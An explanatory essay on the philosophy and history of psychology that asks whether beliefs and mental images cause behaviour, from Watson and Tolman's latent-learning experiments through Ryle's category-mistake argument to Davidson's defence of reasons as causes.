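# Do beliefs and mental images cause behaviour? The category-mistake objection and its replies

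## Beliefs and images as middle terms in early behavioural psychology (to 1948)

People often explain behaviour by citing beliefs and mental images. They say that a woman took an umbrella because she believed it would rain, or that a man found the right turning because he pictured the street. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for over a century about what such explanations mean. Some hold that the belief or image is something inside the person that causes the action. Others hold that looking for such a thing misunderstands the word. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that it is a category mistake, which means treating a term of one logical kind as if it belonged to another. The dispute runs through the history of experimental psychology and has recently returned in arguments over language models, the programs behind chatbots, whose answers people also explain by what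 the program "believes".

If we say that a woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain, "because she believed" might refer to an event. Perhaps at ten past eight the words "it's going to rain" went through her head, or she pictured a wet street, and she went to the cupboard. A datable event of this sort is an *occurrence*. But she may have had no such thought or image and picked up the umbrella while talking about something else, and her family would still say that she believed it would rain. In that case the phrase may refer to a *disposition*, a tendency to do certain things in certain circumstances, as brittleness is a glass's tendency to break when struck. Someone who believes that rain is coming tends to carry an umbrella, bring in the washing and say yes when asked if it will rain. Or the phrase may just be a roundabout way of mentioning the forecast she heard at breakfast.

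Early behavioural psychologists would have called the forecast a *stimulus*, something in the surroundings that acts on the senses, and taking the umbrella a *response*, the behaviour that follows. They disagreed about what comes between the two. A *causal intermediary* is a state or event that a stimulus brings about and that in turn brings about behaviour. If the woman's belief is one, the forecast caused the belief, which caused her to go to the cupboard.

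### Watson and the image

Experimental psychology began as the study of inner experience. Wilhelm Wundt in Germany, and then laboratories elsewhere, trained observers to look inward and report what they found. The results did not replicate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* recounts a notorious quarrel over whether people can think without images. Observers reported imageless thoughts in some laboratories but not in others.

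John B. Watson, an American who had made his career in animal experiments, used that quarrel as his main example in the 1913 paper that launched behaviourism, the programme of making psychology a study of behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The American Response*, by 1910 the only real obstacle to his treating behaviour as the whole of psychology was the higher thought processes, which supposedly went on in images rather than in behaviour. At first Watson accepted that there were such images. When his junior colleague Knight Dunlap told him of his doubts about "the old doctrine of images", Watson objected that he used visual images himself when designing apparatus. He later adopted Dunlap's doubts and went much further. By 1928 he was calling people's memory images of their childhood homes "sheer bunk", a sentimental way of describing tendencies to say certain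 things.

Watson seems to have conflated denying that there are pictures in the head with denying that people have experiences rather like seeing. Dunlap denied the pictures but accepted the experiences. He thought that an image consists of present sensations in the muscles a person uses for looking, and that it still carries a train of thought along. Watson denied both, perhaps because he thought that the first denial committed him to the second.

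Watson also kept more of the middle term than his rhetoric suggests. He wrote in 1913 that there are "no centrally initiated processes" and that thinking is silent speech, made up of slight movements in the speech muscles. But if a stimulus triggers a movement in the larynx, and that movement triggers the next, the first movement is a causal intermediary by any reasonable definition. Watson had moved the middle term from the brain to the throat, where an instrument might one day record it.

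### Tolman's rats

Edward Tolman, who worked at Berkeley from 1918, was also a behaviourist, but he thought that Watson's scheme left out the animal. On the stimulus-response theory he opposed, the nervous system works like a telephone switchboard. Calls come in from the senses and go out to the muscles, and reward strengthens some of the connections. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of later neuroscience, quotes Tolman's caricature of the result, an animal that responds "helplessly" to one stimulus after another. *Place vs. Response Learning* retells a former student's recollection of a lecture in which Tolman said that, at the very least, an "O" for organism must go between the S and the R. He added that the R should become a B, since what occurs is behaviour and not muscle twitches, and jokingly called the result the SOB theory.

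His best-known evidence is an experiment on *latent learning*, learning that does not show in behaviour until something gives the animal a reason to use it. Tolman and C. H. Honzik published it in 1930. They put hungry rats through a maze of fourteen T-shaped units, one run a day for seventeen days, and counted wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day. A second group never found any. A third group found none for the first ten days and then found food from day 11 onwards. (The groups did not all come from one study: Tolman and Honzik took two of them from a companion study of the same year.)

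The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never found food improved only a little. The third group, fed only later, looked much like the second until day 11. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows its errors falling abruptly on day 12 to the level of the rats that had always been fed. Another plot of the data, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, shows the late-fed rats making slightly fewer errors than the regularly fed ones over the last seven days.

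The timing is hard to explain if the brain works like a switchboard. A rat meets the food only after it has finished its run, so day 12 was the first run that the food could affect. If learning is the strengthening of rewarded responses, a single reward should have helped the third group about as little as it had helped the first group at the start. Yet these rats caught up on day 12. They must have learned something about the maze during the ten days in which their behaviour gave little sign of it, and retained it until food gave them a reason to use it. Tolman called it a "cognitive map" in a lecture he published in 1948. On his account, incoming impulses are worked over into a tentative map of routes and surroundings, and the map determines which response the animal makes. Similarly, an *expectation* is what the rat has learned about what a given path leads to.

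The error curves are decent evidence for a lasting change inside the animal, but much weaker evidence that the change is anything like a map. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to several things that they commonly teach: that the experiment proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories could not explain it, and that a cognitive map is the only explanation left. The objection has some force. The unfed rats did improve a little, so something other than food, such as getting out of the maze, may have been rewarding them. A stimulus-response theorist could also explain the result without a map. Clark Hull of Yale, Tolman's chief rival, explained behaviour by quantities such as "habit strength", "drive" and "incentive", as *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal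 Cognitive Map*, a memoir of the field, describes. His followers could hold that the habit had been growing unseen for ten days and that food supplied the missing incentive, though on this account something in the rat must still last from day 10 to day 12.

The case for the map itself relied more on a later study, which Tolman ran with two colleagues in 1946. Rats first learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then replaced the maze with an arena from which many paths fanned out, and a number of rats picked the path that ran straight towards where the food had been. Many writers have concluded that these rats had stored the layout. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, points out that a lamp shone at the goal in both phases, a detail most retellings leave out. A rat could solve the problem without a map by heading for the light, a stimulus in plain view.

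Delmore goes further and argues that Tolman never meant the map as a representation inside the rat, but as a device for sorting out which variables matter, and that he hardly mentioned it again. The best evidence is a 1959 passage in which Tolman called his middle terms, including beliefs and expectancies, "merely an aid to thinking". This is strong evidence of Tolman's late view, but it is hard to reconcile with his 1948 lecture, where he wrote that something like a map "gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore reads this as loose metaphor. The wording is certainly loose, but a simpler reading is that Tolman wanted the map to be a cause of behaviour, while his official philosophy of science allowed him to treat it only as a convenient summary.

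### Two kinds of middle term

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) found the same ambiguity throughout the learning theory of their day. Theorists used "intervening variable" sometimes for a summary of observations and sometimes for a thing they supposed to exist. MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed a separate name for each.

An *intervening variable*, in their usage, is a quantity that a theorist defines wholly by observed relations between stimuli and responses, with no claim that it exists inside the organism. The model is the electrical resistance of a wire. To state the resistance is to state how much current a given voltage will produce. Their main psychological example is Hull's habit strength, H, which he computed from four things that an experimenter can measure:

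H = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t the delay before the reward, t′ the interval between stimulus and response, and N the number of rewarded trials. The base of natural logarithms is e, and the other letters are constants. H rises towards a ceiling as rewards get larger and more numerous, and falls as the delays get longer. With drive and similar factors held constant, the strength of the response is proportional to H.

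On MacCorquodale and Meehl's analysis, asking whether habit strength really exists can only mean asking whether the four measured quantities and the response are related as in the equation. If they are, habit strength exists in a trivial sense, and nobody can accept the data but reject the concept. A theorist could also multiply out the brackets and regroup the terms. MacCorquodale and Meehl count fifteen equivalent sets of intervening variables that could be produced this way, and convenience is the only ground for choosing among them.

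A *hypothetical construct* is an unobserved state or process that a theorist claims to exist and to have properties beyond the data that suggested it. Examples are the electron in physics and Hull's "fractional anticipatory goal response" in psychology. Hull's construct is roughly a fragment of the eating movement that the animal makes before it gets to the food, and that sends sensations of its own back into the nervous system. Whether rats do this is a factual question, and the answer could be no even if every law Hull derived from the idea held, because some other process might yield the same laws. MacCorquodale and Meehl compare this to the theory of gases. One can deduce that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature by assuming that a gas consists of tiny colliding particles, but one can't deduce that the particles exist from that law alone.

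MacCorquodale and Meehl did not object to hypothetical constructs as such. They objected to introducing a word as an intervening variable, which only summarises observations, and later using it as a hypothetical construct. Freud's "libido" may first appear as a harmless label for a set of sexual needs, but a few chapters later it flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety. A theorist who relies on these causal properties has to explain how a nervous system without pipes or fluid could have them. "Belief" can shift in the same way. It needs no such explanation as shorthand for "heard the forecast and will probably take an umbrella", but it does once it names a state that sent the woman to the cupboard.

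MacCorquodale and Meehl classed Tolman's own variables as intervening variables because of how he defined them. On his definition, these middle terms did not name anything inside the animal. Yet in the 1930 experiment, the rats' behaviour on day 12 seemed to require something inside them that had lasted since day 10.

### The intervention test

A diagram makes it easier to see whether a middle term names a cause. From left to right, three boxes hold the stimulus, the supposed state of the person or animal, and the response, with an arrow from each box to the next. In *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, Moore (2013) sets out this scheme as S, O and R to argue against it.

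In a rival diagram, one arrow runs from the stimulus to the middle box and another directly to the response, but no arrow joins the middle box to the response. On this picture, the belief accompanies the behaviour but does not help produce it. Someone who only varies stimuli and watches may never tell the two diagrams apart, because the middle box and the response change together in both.

We can separate them with the *intervention test*, which means changing the supposed middle state while keeping the stimulus fixed and seeing whether behaviour changes. The idea comes from an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward developed long after these debates. On his account, roughly, one thing causes another if we could change the second by changing the first and nothing else that affects the second. Other influences must stay fixed because a drug that wiped out a rat's memory of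 the maze and also numbed its legs would change its running without showing that the memory had played any part.

Habit strength (H), as Hull's equation defines it, cannot be put to the test, because it cannot change while the four measured quantities in the equation are held fixed. That is why only a hypothetical construct can be a causal intermediary. An electrician lowers a wire's resistance by changing the wire, and "resistance" then stands for something about the metal as well as for a ratio of volts to amps. So the claim that a wire's high resistance keeps the current down is not a counterexample.

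The test is hard to carry out on people. A friend who changes the woman's mind by telling her that the forecast was for another town has also changed the left box. Tolman and Honzik had the same problem. They added food, which is a stimulus, rather than directly altering what the rats had learned, and they inferred the middle link from the delay between what the rats had met and what they later did. B. F. Skinner, a later and more radical behaviourist, thought psychologists could skip even a real middle link, because they could already predict and control behaviour from the environment behind it.

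Some critics reject the diagram itself because they think the question was never causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* illustrates their reasoning with a patient who arrives on time for a two o'clock dental appointment. According to analytical behaviourism, a theory about what mental words mean, her belief that she has the appointment is a set of tendencies, one of which is to arrive at two. Causes must be distinct from their effects, as Hume taught. The belief is not distinct from the arrival, so it cannot have caused it, and there is nothing to put in the diagram's middle box.

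A patient can believe her appointment is at two but never arrive because she gets stuck in a lift, so the belief can't simply be the arrival. The belief also doesn't produce the behaviour on its own, since she must want to keep the appointment, and "want" is another mental word. The analytical behaviourist can make the weaker claim that nobody can say what the belief is without mentioning arrivals and similar behaviour, but it is much less clear that this would mean the belief causes nothing.

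## Ryle's category mistake and his account of mental terms (1949)

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, made the best-known case for rejecting the diagram. His target was a view he traced to Descartes and called the "official doctrine". On this view, every person has a bodily life, which takes up space, obeys the laws of mechanics and is visible to everybody, and a mental life, which takes up no space and which only its owner can observe. The two somehow affect each other, so that a decision moves the legs and a flash of light at the eye brings about a perception. Ryle's rude name for this view was the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine.

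In his opening chapter, *Descartes' myth*, Ryle explains how he thinks the doctrine arose. Galileo had shown that mechanics could cover everything in space. Descartes accepted this as a scientist, but as a religious man he could not accept that people differ from clockwork only in being more complicated. So he kept the mechanical vocabulary of things, states, causes and effects, but said that mental things and causes were non-mechanical. Ryle called the result a "para-mechanical hypothesis".

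Daniel Dennett, a former student of Ryle's, asks in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* who was supposed to have championed this doctrine, and whether anyone had. Few philosophers now believe in a non-physical mind, but Ryle's objection may also apply to someone who puts a brain state in the diagram's middle box. Julia Tanney, in her commentary for the 2009 edition of Ryle's book, argues that materialists who try to fit mental causes into a physical world have given up the non-physical mind but kept much of the doctrine.

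### The university and the colleges

In Ryle's example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. He has made a category mistake by treating the university as another institution alongside these, when it is the way they are all organised. Ryle also describes a man at his first cricket match who can see who bowls, bats and keeps wicket, but not whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do those jobs, and a player who bowls keenly is not performing a second task in addition to bowling.

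These people don't know how to use a word, but Ryle was more interested in people who use a word well until they start to theorise. Someone can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer and still wonder why he never meets him in the street. If he keeps thinking of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will conclude that this citizen is very elusive. Ryle thought that philosophers came to believe in the ghost in the same way. They saw that talk about thinking and wanting does not describe mechanical processes in the body, assumed that it must describe processes of some other sort, and concluded that these were hidden.

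He also offered a rough test. We can join terms of the same category with "and", as in "a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove", but joining terms of different categories produces nonsense or a joke. It is nonsense to say that someone bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves, and "she came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair" is funny because "in" has two senses there. Ryle held that it is absurd in the same way to say that bodily movements have both mechanical and mental causes. He accepted that mental processes occur, and gave doing long division and making a joke as examples. But he claimed that "occur" has a different meaning for mental processes than for physical ones, so the two cannot be listed together.

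This argument against mental causes is weaker than it looks. The lady came home both in tears and in a sedan-chair, and an uncomfortable ride may well have caused the tears, even if joining the two phrases with "and" makes a joke. Team spirit can likewise cause a team to win, though it is not an extra job on the field. The examples also differ from one another. A university is an organisation of parts, team spirit is a manner of doing things, and the Average Taxpayer is an arithmetical device. According to MIT's course notes on the chapter, it is not completely clear what they have in common. So a lot depends on what kind of term "belief" or "vanity" is, and Ryle spent much of the book on that question.

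### Why the glass broke

If someone asks why a glass broke, we might say that a stone hit it or that it was brittle. The stone's impact is an occurrence, and it caused the breaking. Brittleness is a disposition, which Ryle expressed as an if-then statement: if something struck or twisted the glass sharply, it would fly into pieces rather than stretch or dissolve. The impact meets the "if" condition, and the general statement links it to the shattering. So "because it was brittle" explains the breaking, but Ryle held that it doesn't report a further event inside the glass.

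Ryle thought that "he boasted from vanity" explains in the same way as "it broke because it was brittle". It means that the man boasted on meeting a stranger, and that this fits his tendency to do whatever he thinks will win other people's admiration and envy whenever he sees a chance. Meeting the stranger triggered the boast. In another of Ryle's examples, a man passes the salt out of politeness. His politeness is his general readiness to do such things, and hearing his neighbour ask made him do it at that moment.

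The rival account is that an impulse of vanity came over the man and caused the boast. Ryle has several arguments against this, most of them good. If vain people felt a recognisable pang of vanity every time they showed off, they would be the first to know that they were vain, but they are usually the last. On the same account, someone with a strong interest in symbolic logic would have frequent, sharp pangs of interest, which would make it harder for him to concentrate on logic. Even between pangs, he would still be studying out of interest.

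Evidence is also a problem. Even if a man reported a vanity itch just before he boasted, many other things happening at the time might have caused the boast. Yet people do find out each other's motives. To find out whether someone left a well-paid post for a humble government job out of patriotism or to escape military service, they look at what he says and does on other occasions, and do not press him to remember his twinges.

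These arguments count against the idea that a motive is a feeling, but not against the idea that it is a lasting state that nobody feels, such as a state of the brain. Ryle's argument against the second idea is much shorter. He says that motives are not happenings, and so are the wrong type of thing to be causes. This assumes that only happenings are causes, which philosophers in the 1960s attacked by asking what in the glass makes it brittle.

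Ryle classes belief with motives. A skater who believes that the ice is thin skates warily, warns other people, shudders, imagines accidents and agrees when somebody says that the ice is thin. None of these alone is the belief. Unlike brittleness, which shows itself in more or less one way, belief shows itself in indefinitely many ways. Ryle compares belief to the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, which Jane Austen could convey only by showing her in many different situations.

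Ryle thought that philosophers go wrong by expecting each belief to have one characteristic exercise, such as an inner assertion that the ice is thin. Nobody observes these assertions, so philosophers conclude that people make them in private. But a skater who keeps telling himself that the ice will hold, while staying near the edge and calling his children back from the middle, plainly has doubts.

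On this account, "she believes that it will rain" is what Ryle called an *inference-ticket*. It entitles us to infer one fact about her from another, for example that she will take the umbrella from the fact that she is going out. Ryle expected some people to insist that some present state in her must make this inference reliable. He replied that their only evidence for such a state would be the success of the inferences, and that assuming it existed would not help them predict anything they could not already predict.

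Ryle's account is close to what MacCorquodale and Meehl had said about intervening variables the year before. It is right about Hull's habit strength. Whether it is right about belief depends on whether anyone can identify the state by some means other than observing behaviour, and Ryle could not rule that out by examining the word "belief".

### Picturing without pictures

Imagining needs separate treatment, because picturing something is plainly an event. For example, a man hears someone mention a blacksmith's forge and at once pictures a smithy he knew as a child, with the red horseshoe on the anvil. Ryle accepted that this happens and denied only that the man is looking at anything. He summarised his view as "imaging occurs, but images are not seen".

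Ryle argues that someone who pictures Helvellyn, a mountain in the Lake District, with his eyes shut is not seeing a private picture of it. The word "picture" encourages the mistake of supposing that he is, because there are also paintings and photographs of mountains. Ryle's best argument against this is about smell. A man who remembers a smithy may also "smell" the singed hoof, and nobody would say that he is smelling a copy of the smell, because we have no notion of such a copy. If smelling something in the mind's nose needs no copy, then seeing something in the mind's eye may not need one either.

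Ryle also discusses a child who imagines her doll smiling. If she were looking at a picture of a smile in some inner space, the smile would not be on the doll's lips, where she imagines it. Ryle thought that asking where the imagined smile really is makes as little sense as asking an actor where he has put the body after a stage murder.

For Ryle, to picture Helvellyn is to use one's knowledge of how it looks. Similarly, someone who knows a tune can use that knowledge to follow a performance, to hum, to notice a wrong note, or to run through the tune silently. In the last case he is ready for each note when it is due, though no note comes. Ryle compares this with sparring, in which two boxers go through the moves of a fight without trying to hurt each other. He also points out that a person must know how a tune goes to have it running in his head, but not to hear it, so imagining a tune can't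 just be a fainter kind of hearing.

This puts Ryle closer to Dunlap than to Watson, since he rejected inner pictures but accepted the experience of imagining. He thought it likely that people who imagine themselves talking slightly tense the muscles they use to talk, but he regarded this as a question of fact that did not concern him. He also set aside the mechanism of imagining as a "wires and pulleys" question, saying that we can understand what it means to have a tune in one's head without answering it. He was right about that, but the mechanism might include something in the brain that is laid out like a picture and guides what the person does without anyone looking at it. Ryle's arguments are about what people see when they imagine, so they do not rule this out.

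### Pains and tunes

The dispositional account fits belief and vanity well. Both last through sleep, neither has a feeling of its own, and other people can judge both by watching what someone does over time. The account fits a tune in the head badly, because a tune starts at a particular moment, may stop halfway through, and can continue in someone who has no inclination to hum it.

In some of Ryle's own examples, imagining looks like a causal intermediary. The rattle of a train sets "Rule Britannia" running in a passenger's head, and Ryle elsewhere mentions a man on a train whose neighbour sees him beating time to a tune in his head. If both happen to one passenger, the rattle has started the tune, and the tune has apparently made him beat time. If the same rattle had started a waltz in his head, he would presumably have beaten time in threes, which suggests that the tune affects the beating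 and does not merely accompany it. Ryle also describes a writer, unsure of a spelling, who pictures the rest of the word on the page and inks it in. Ryle says that the more vividly the writer seems to see the word, the more easily he can copy it. This is hard to read as anything but a claim that picturing the word helps him write it.

Pain fits Ryle's account no better than the tune does. A man with grit in his eye tends to rub it and to complain, but he has these tendencies because of the pain he feels now. Ryle saw the difficulty. He noted that we locate hurts and itches where we locate the grit, that they are not moods, and that they are not perceptions, since an itch cannot be clear or unclear. He admitted that he did not know what else to say about such words, except that there was "much more to be said".

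Tanney writes that many readers, including the later Ryle, have felt that the book plays down episodes of this kind too much. She also defends part of his complaint, that the official doctrine takes silent humming and dreaming as the model for everything mental, including beliefs and character traits. Ryle can be right that this is a bad model for belief even if a pain causes a man to rub his eye.

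### The regress

Ryle had another argument, which does not depend on categories, against the "intellectualist legend", the view that to act intelligently is first to think out what to do and then to do it. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook.

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an earlier act of thinking, itself intelligent, guides it.
2. Thinking about what to do is something that people do well or badly. A man who sees someone drowning and calls to mind a recipe has thought, but stupidly.
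3. So, by step 1, his thinking is intelligent only if a still earlier piece of intelligent thinking guided it, this time about what to think about.
4. The same goes for that earlier thinking, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can get through an endless series before acting, so nobody ever acts intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Ryle adds that finding the right rule is not enough, because a rule is general and somebody has to apply it to the case at hand. A soldier does not become a shrewd general just by agreeing with Clausewitz. The American psychologist Edwin Guthrie had already made a related complaint, that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought", since knowing a maze is not the same as running it. Ryle accepts that people often plan before they act, as chess players do. He concludes only that planning cannot be what makes every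 intelligent act intelligent.

In a 1968 paper, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a view close to the one Ryle attacked. He imagined a little man in the head who, when someone wants to tie his shoes, takes down a book on tying shoes and follows the instructions. No such man exists, but a computer can follow instructions without one. Some of its instructions call up further lists, which eventually lead to elementary operations. The machine carries these out because of how its parts fit together, without further instructions. Fodor proposed that the nervous system works in this way. He said that people know the rules *tacitly*, meaning that the rules guide their actions even though people cannot state them.

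Dennett's reply, from the 1970s, concentrates on intelligence. He argues that a theorist may explain an intelligent agent by supposing a committee of agents inside it, as long as each member is stupider than the whole. The theorist then explains each member by a committee of still stupider agents, and eventually reaches agents that only answer yes or no, which a switch can do.

Both replies stop the regress at the same place. Step 1 requires every guiding process to be intelligent, but Fodor and Dennett let the chain end in processes that are neither intelligent nor stupid, such as a switch closing, and these need no further guidance. In a way this concedes Ryle's point that an act cannot always get its intelligence from an earlier intelligent act. But that point has little bearing on causes, because every intelligent act could have causes inside the person even if no intelligent thinking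 came before it.

The replies show that inner rules could explain behaviour, but a theorist still has to show that they do. The theorist has to explain how a mechanism selects the one relevant rule from thousands, which is the step where Ryle's man on the riverbank went wrong. The theorist also has to show that the rules are stored in the person. A list of instructions might describe how someone ties his shoes without being stored in him, just as an equation describes the path of a thrown ball without being stored in the ball. The intervention test would help, because if the list is stored, changing one entry should change how the person ties his shoes.

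### What makes two terms differ in category?

U. T. Place, another philosopher who had studied under Ryle, lists the notion of a category mistake among Ryle's failures and the analysis of dispositional statements among his achievements (*Ryle's Behaviorism*, 1999). *The Concept of Mind* gives many examples of category mistakes but no criterion for telling when two terms differ in category.

Ryle had suggested a test for category differences in a 1938 paper. Two names belong to different categories if one makes sense in the gap of a sentence such as "... is in bed" and the other makes nonsense. "Gilbert Ryle" makes sense there but "Saturday" does not, so they differ in category. J. J. C. Smart objected in 1953 that this test produces far too many categories. "The seat of the ... is hard" makes sense with "chair" but not with "bed", so the test would put chairs and beds in different categories,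 as it would almost any two things.

Fred Sommers tried to do better, around 1960, by comparing the ranges of things to which predicates can sensibly apply. He proposed that any two ranges are either separate or nested, so that together they form a tree. If two ranges seem to overlap only in part, a word has two senses, as "hard" does when applied to chairs and to questions. The tree is an improvement, but Sommers had to build it from people's judgements about which sentences are nonsense, and those judgements are in dispute when one side says that a belief cannot be a cause.

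The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Category Mistakes*, by Ofra Magidor, says that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory definition of a category mistake. It starts instead from clear examples, such as "The number two is blue", and asks what is wrong with them. Ryle thought that such sentences were meaningless, and in the 1940s and 1950s most philosophers agreed. Among the dissenters, W. V. Quine attributed the orthodox view to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Magidor argued in a 2013 book that the sentences have a meaning but take for granted something that the people talking do not accept. "The number two is blue", for example, takes for granted that the number has a colour.

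Whichever account is right, the oddness of a sentence is poor evidence that a causal claim is false. If category mistakes are meaningless, their denials are meaningless too. "The number two isn't blue" is about as odd as "The number two is blue". So a philosopher who thinks that "her belief caused her to take the umbrella" is meaningless cannot say that her belief did *not* cause it. He can say at most that the question has no answer. Ryle said roughly this about the question of whether everything is mind or everything is matter.

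If Magidor is right, whether a sentence sounds odd depends on what speakers assume, and they may assume something false. She mentions "The priest is pregnant", which sounds odd where everyone assumes that priests are men and unremarkable where they don't. That oddness is no reason to think that no priest could be pregnant. In any case, "her belief caused her to take the umbrella" does not sound odd to most people. It looks like a mistake only to someone who already accepts Ryle's theory of dispositions, so the charge of a category mistake depends on that theory and cannot be used to support it.

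### Beliefs, desires and the rain

Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm both found a problem with Ryle's theory, in books published in 1957. A brittle glass breaks when a stone hits it hard enough, but what someone does when she believes that it will rain depends on what else she believes and wants. She takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, believes that the umbrella will keep her dry, and does not believe that it is broken. Geach's example is Samuel Johnson, who once stood bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market-place as a penance for disobeying his father. Johnson may have been standing there without a hat before the shower came. If so, he was acting on his belief that it would rain, but nobody could have seen this without knowing that he wanted to get wet.

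A belief is compatible with almost any behaviour, given suitable desires, and the same is true of a desire, given suitable beliefs. Chisholm argued that every attempt to define a belief in terms of behaviour either fails or uses another mental term.

Ryle's own formulas still contain mental words, so an analytical behaviourist cannot use them. His vain man does whatever he *thinks* will win admiration, and his skater acts warily if he knows that the ice is thin and also *cares* whether it is.

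How much Geach and Chisholm's objection damages Ryle's account depends on whether he wanted definitions of that kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, people usually take him to have proposed replacing dualism with philosophical behaviourism. Tanney thinks they misread him, and Ryle's text seems to support her. He writes that spelling out even what we mean by calling an animal gregarious would take an infinite series of if-then statements, which he would be unlikely to say if he planned to provide such a series. He can therefore accept what Geach and Chisholm say and still call belief a disposition.

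The comparison with glass becomes less helpful, though, when people share a belief but act differently. Suppose Johnson and a man who hates getting wet see the same dark cloud and both expect rain. Johnson takes off his hat and the other man runs for a doorway, because they want different things. We would expect this if beliefs and desires were separate states that combine to produce behaviour. It doesn't prove that they are, because a long enough list of if-then statements could describe the same pattern without mentioning causes.

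## Reasons and inner states as causes: the replies of the 1960s

Around 1960 many philosophers would have denied that Johnson's wish to do penance caused him to stand bareheaded in the rain. They agreed that the wish was his reason, but held that a reason for doing something is never its cause. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, they thought that even in "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", the word "because" does not introduce a cause of the kneeling.

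### The logical-connection argument

Ryle had said that motives are the wrong type of thing to be causes. The philosopher A. I. Melden gave a further argument in *Free Action* (1961), starting from Hume's point that causes are distinct from their effects. If so, we should be able to identify a cause without mentioning its effect. We can describe a spark without mentioning explosions, and we learn only from experience that sparks set off gas. But the desire that led a man to turn on the light is naturally described as "the desire to turn on the light", and it is hard to identify it without mentioning the action. Melden concluded that the desire is not "logically distinct" from the action and so cannot be its cause. Analytical behaviourists had reasoned in much the same way about the dental patient's belief and her arrival at two o'clock.

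Melden still had to say how a reason explains an action. In his main example, a driver approaching a turn raises his arm to signal. An onlooker who doesn't know the custom sees only a man raising his arm for no obvious purpose. When she learns he was signalling, she can see the movement as part of driving, with its rules and conventions. Melden thought this new description was itself the explanation, and that causes were "wholly irrelevant to the understanding we seek".

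Elizabeth Anscombe, a pupil of Wittgenstein's, held a related view in *Intention* (1957). She argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in a certain sense, in which the answer gives the agent's reason and shows what he saw as desirable in acting. He can usually answer at once, without observing himself or gathering evidence, whereas people normally discover causes by observation. Anscombe did allow for mental causes. Someone may know straight away, for example, that a face at the window made him jump. But she thought "a face at the window" was a different kind of answer from one that gives the agent's reason, such as "to signal a turn".

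### Davidson's reply

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), turned most philosophers against this view. Davidson accepted much of what Melden and Anscombe had said, including that giving a reason redescribes the action and shows what the agent saw in it. He called the full reason a *primary reason*. It combines a *pro attitude* towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, with a belief that the action is of that kind. The woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry and believes that taking the umbrella will keep her dry. Davidson claimed that such a pair explains the action by causing it.

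Davidson's answer to Melden depends on the difference between an event and a description of it. Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson says the man has done one thing, which can be described in these four ways. (Anscombe had said the same of a man who pumps poisoned water into a house.) The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although these were the same event. So a reason explains an action only under some descriptions, and we should expect those to resemble our descriptions of the reason. But the event has the same causes however we describe it.

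A logical link between two descriptions therefore doesn't rule out a causal link between the things described. If a spark caused an explosion, "the cause of the explosion" is a true description of the spark. Substituting this description for "the spark" gives "The cause of the explosion caused the explosion", which is true by logic alone, but the spark still caused the explosion. Ordinary words often work like this. Calling an injury a burn mentions its cause, but nobody infers that heat cannot cause burns.

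The link between wanting to turn on the light and turning it on is also slight. Someone can have the desire and never act on it, or turn on the light by accident with his elbow. Davidson admitted that a desire would be an uninformative cause if wanting something were just doing whatever one thinks will bring it about. "It dissolved because it was water-soluble" is uninformative in that way, and a chemist would do better to cite the crystal structure. But people's desires also show in their feelings and in many other actions, so we can find out about a desire without relying on the action it explains.

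So far this shows only that reasons could be causes. To argue that they are causes, Davidson starts from the fact that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. A man exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks that exercise will help. It doesn't follow that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight, since he may go to the gym only for the company.

Suppose that Melden's driver sees a friend on the pavement as he approaches the turn. He wants to signal and he wants to greet his friend, and he believes that raising his arm would achieve either aim. He raises his arm. Both reasons would justify the action, and the road, the rules and the conventions are the same whichever reason he acted on. Yet he may have raised his arm only to greet his friend. Melden cannot settle the matter by calling the movement a signal, because whether it was a signal is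 the question. On Davidson's account, the driver acted on the reason that caused his arm to go up. To apply the intervention test, we ask whether he would have raised his arm if he had still been angry with his friend after a quarrel and had not wanted to greet him. If his arm would have stayed down, with the same turn ahead and the same man on the pavement, he raised it to greet his friend and not to signal.

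An opponent might try to draw the distinction without causes, perhaps by asking what the driver would have said at the time. His answer would be good evidence, but he could be wrong. In Davidson's own example, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and is mistaken about which motive made him do it. He can be mistaken only if there is a fact about which motive it was. Davidson said that until somebody produced a satisfactory non-causal account, the causal account was the only one that explained the "because". Some philosophers have since tried to produce a non-causal account that does.

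Ryle's objection that motives are not happenings looks weak given Davidson's examples. A bridge can collapse because of a structural defect, which is a state, not an event. Some event must also have set off the collapse, but actions usually have such an event too. For example, a driver notices his turn coming up and then signals. Melden had challenged his opponents to find an event common to all cases of raising an arm. They can't, but this doesn't show that actions lack causes, since nobody can find an event common to all bridge collapses.

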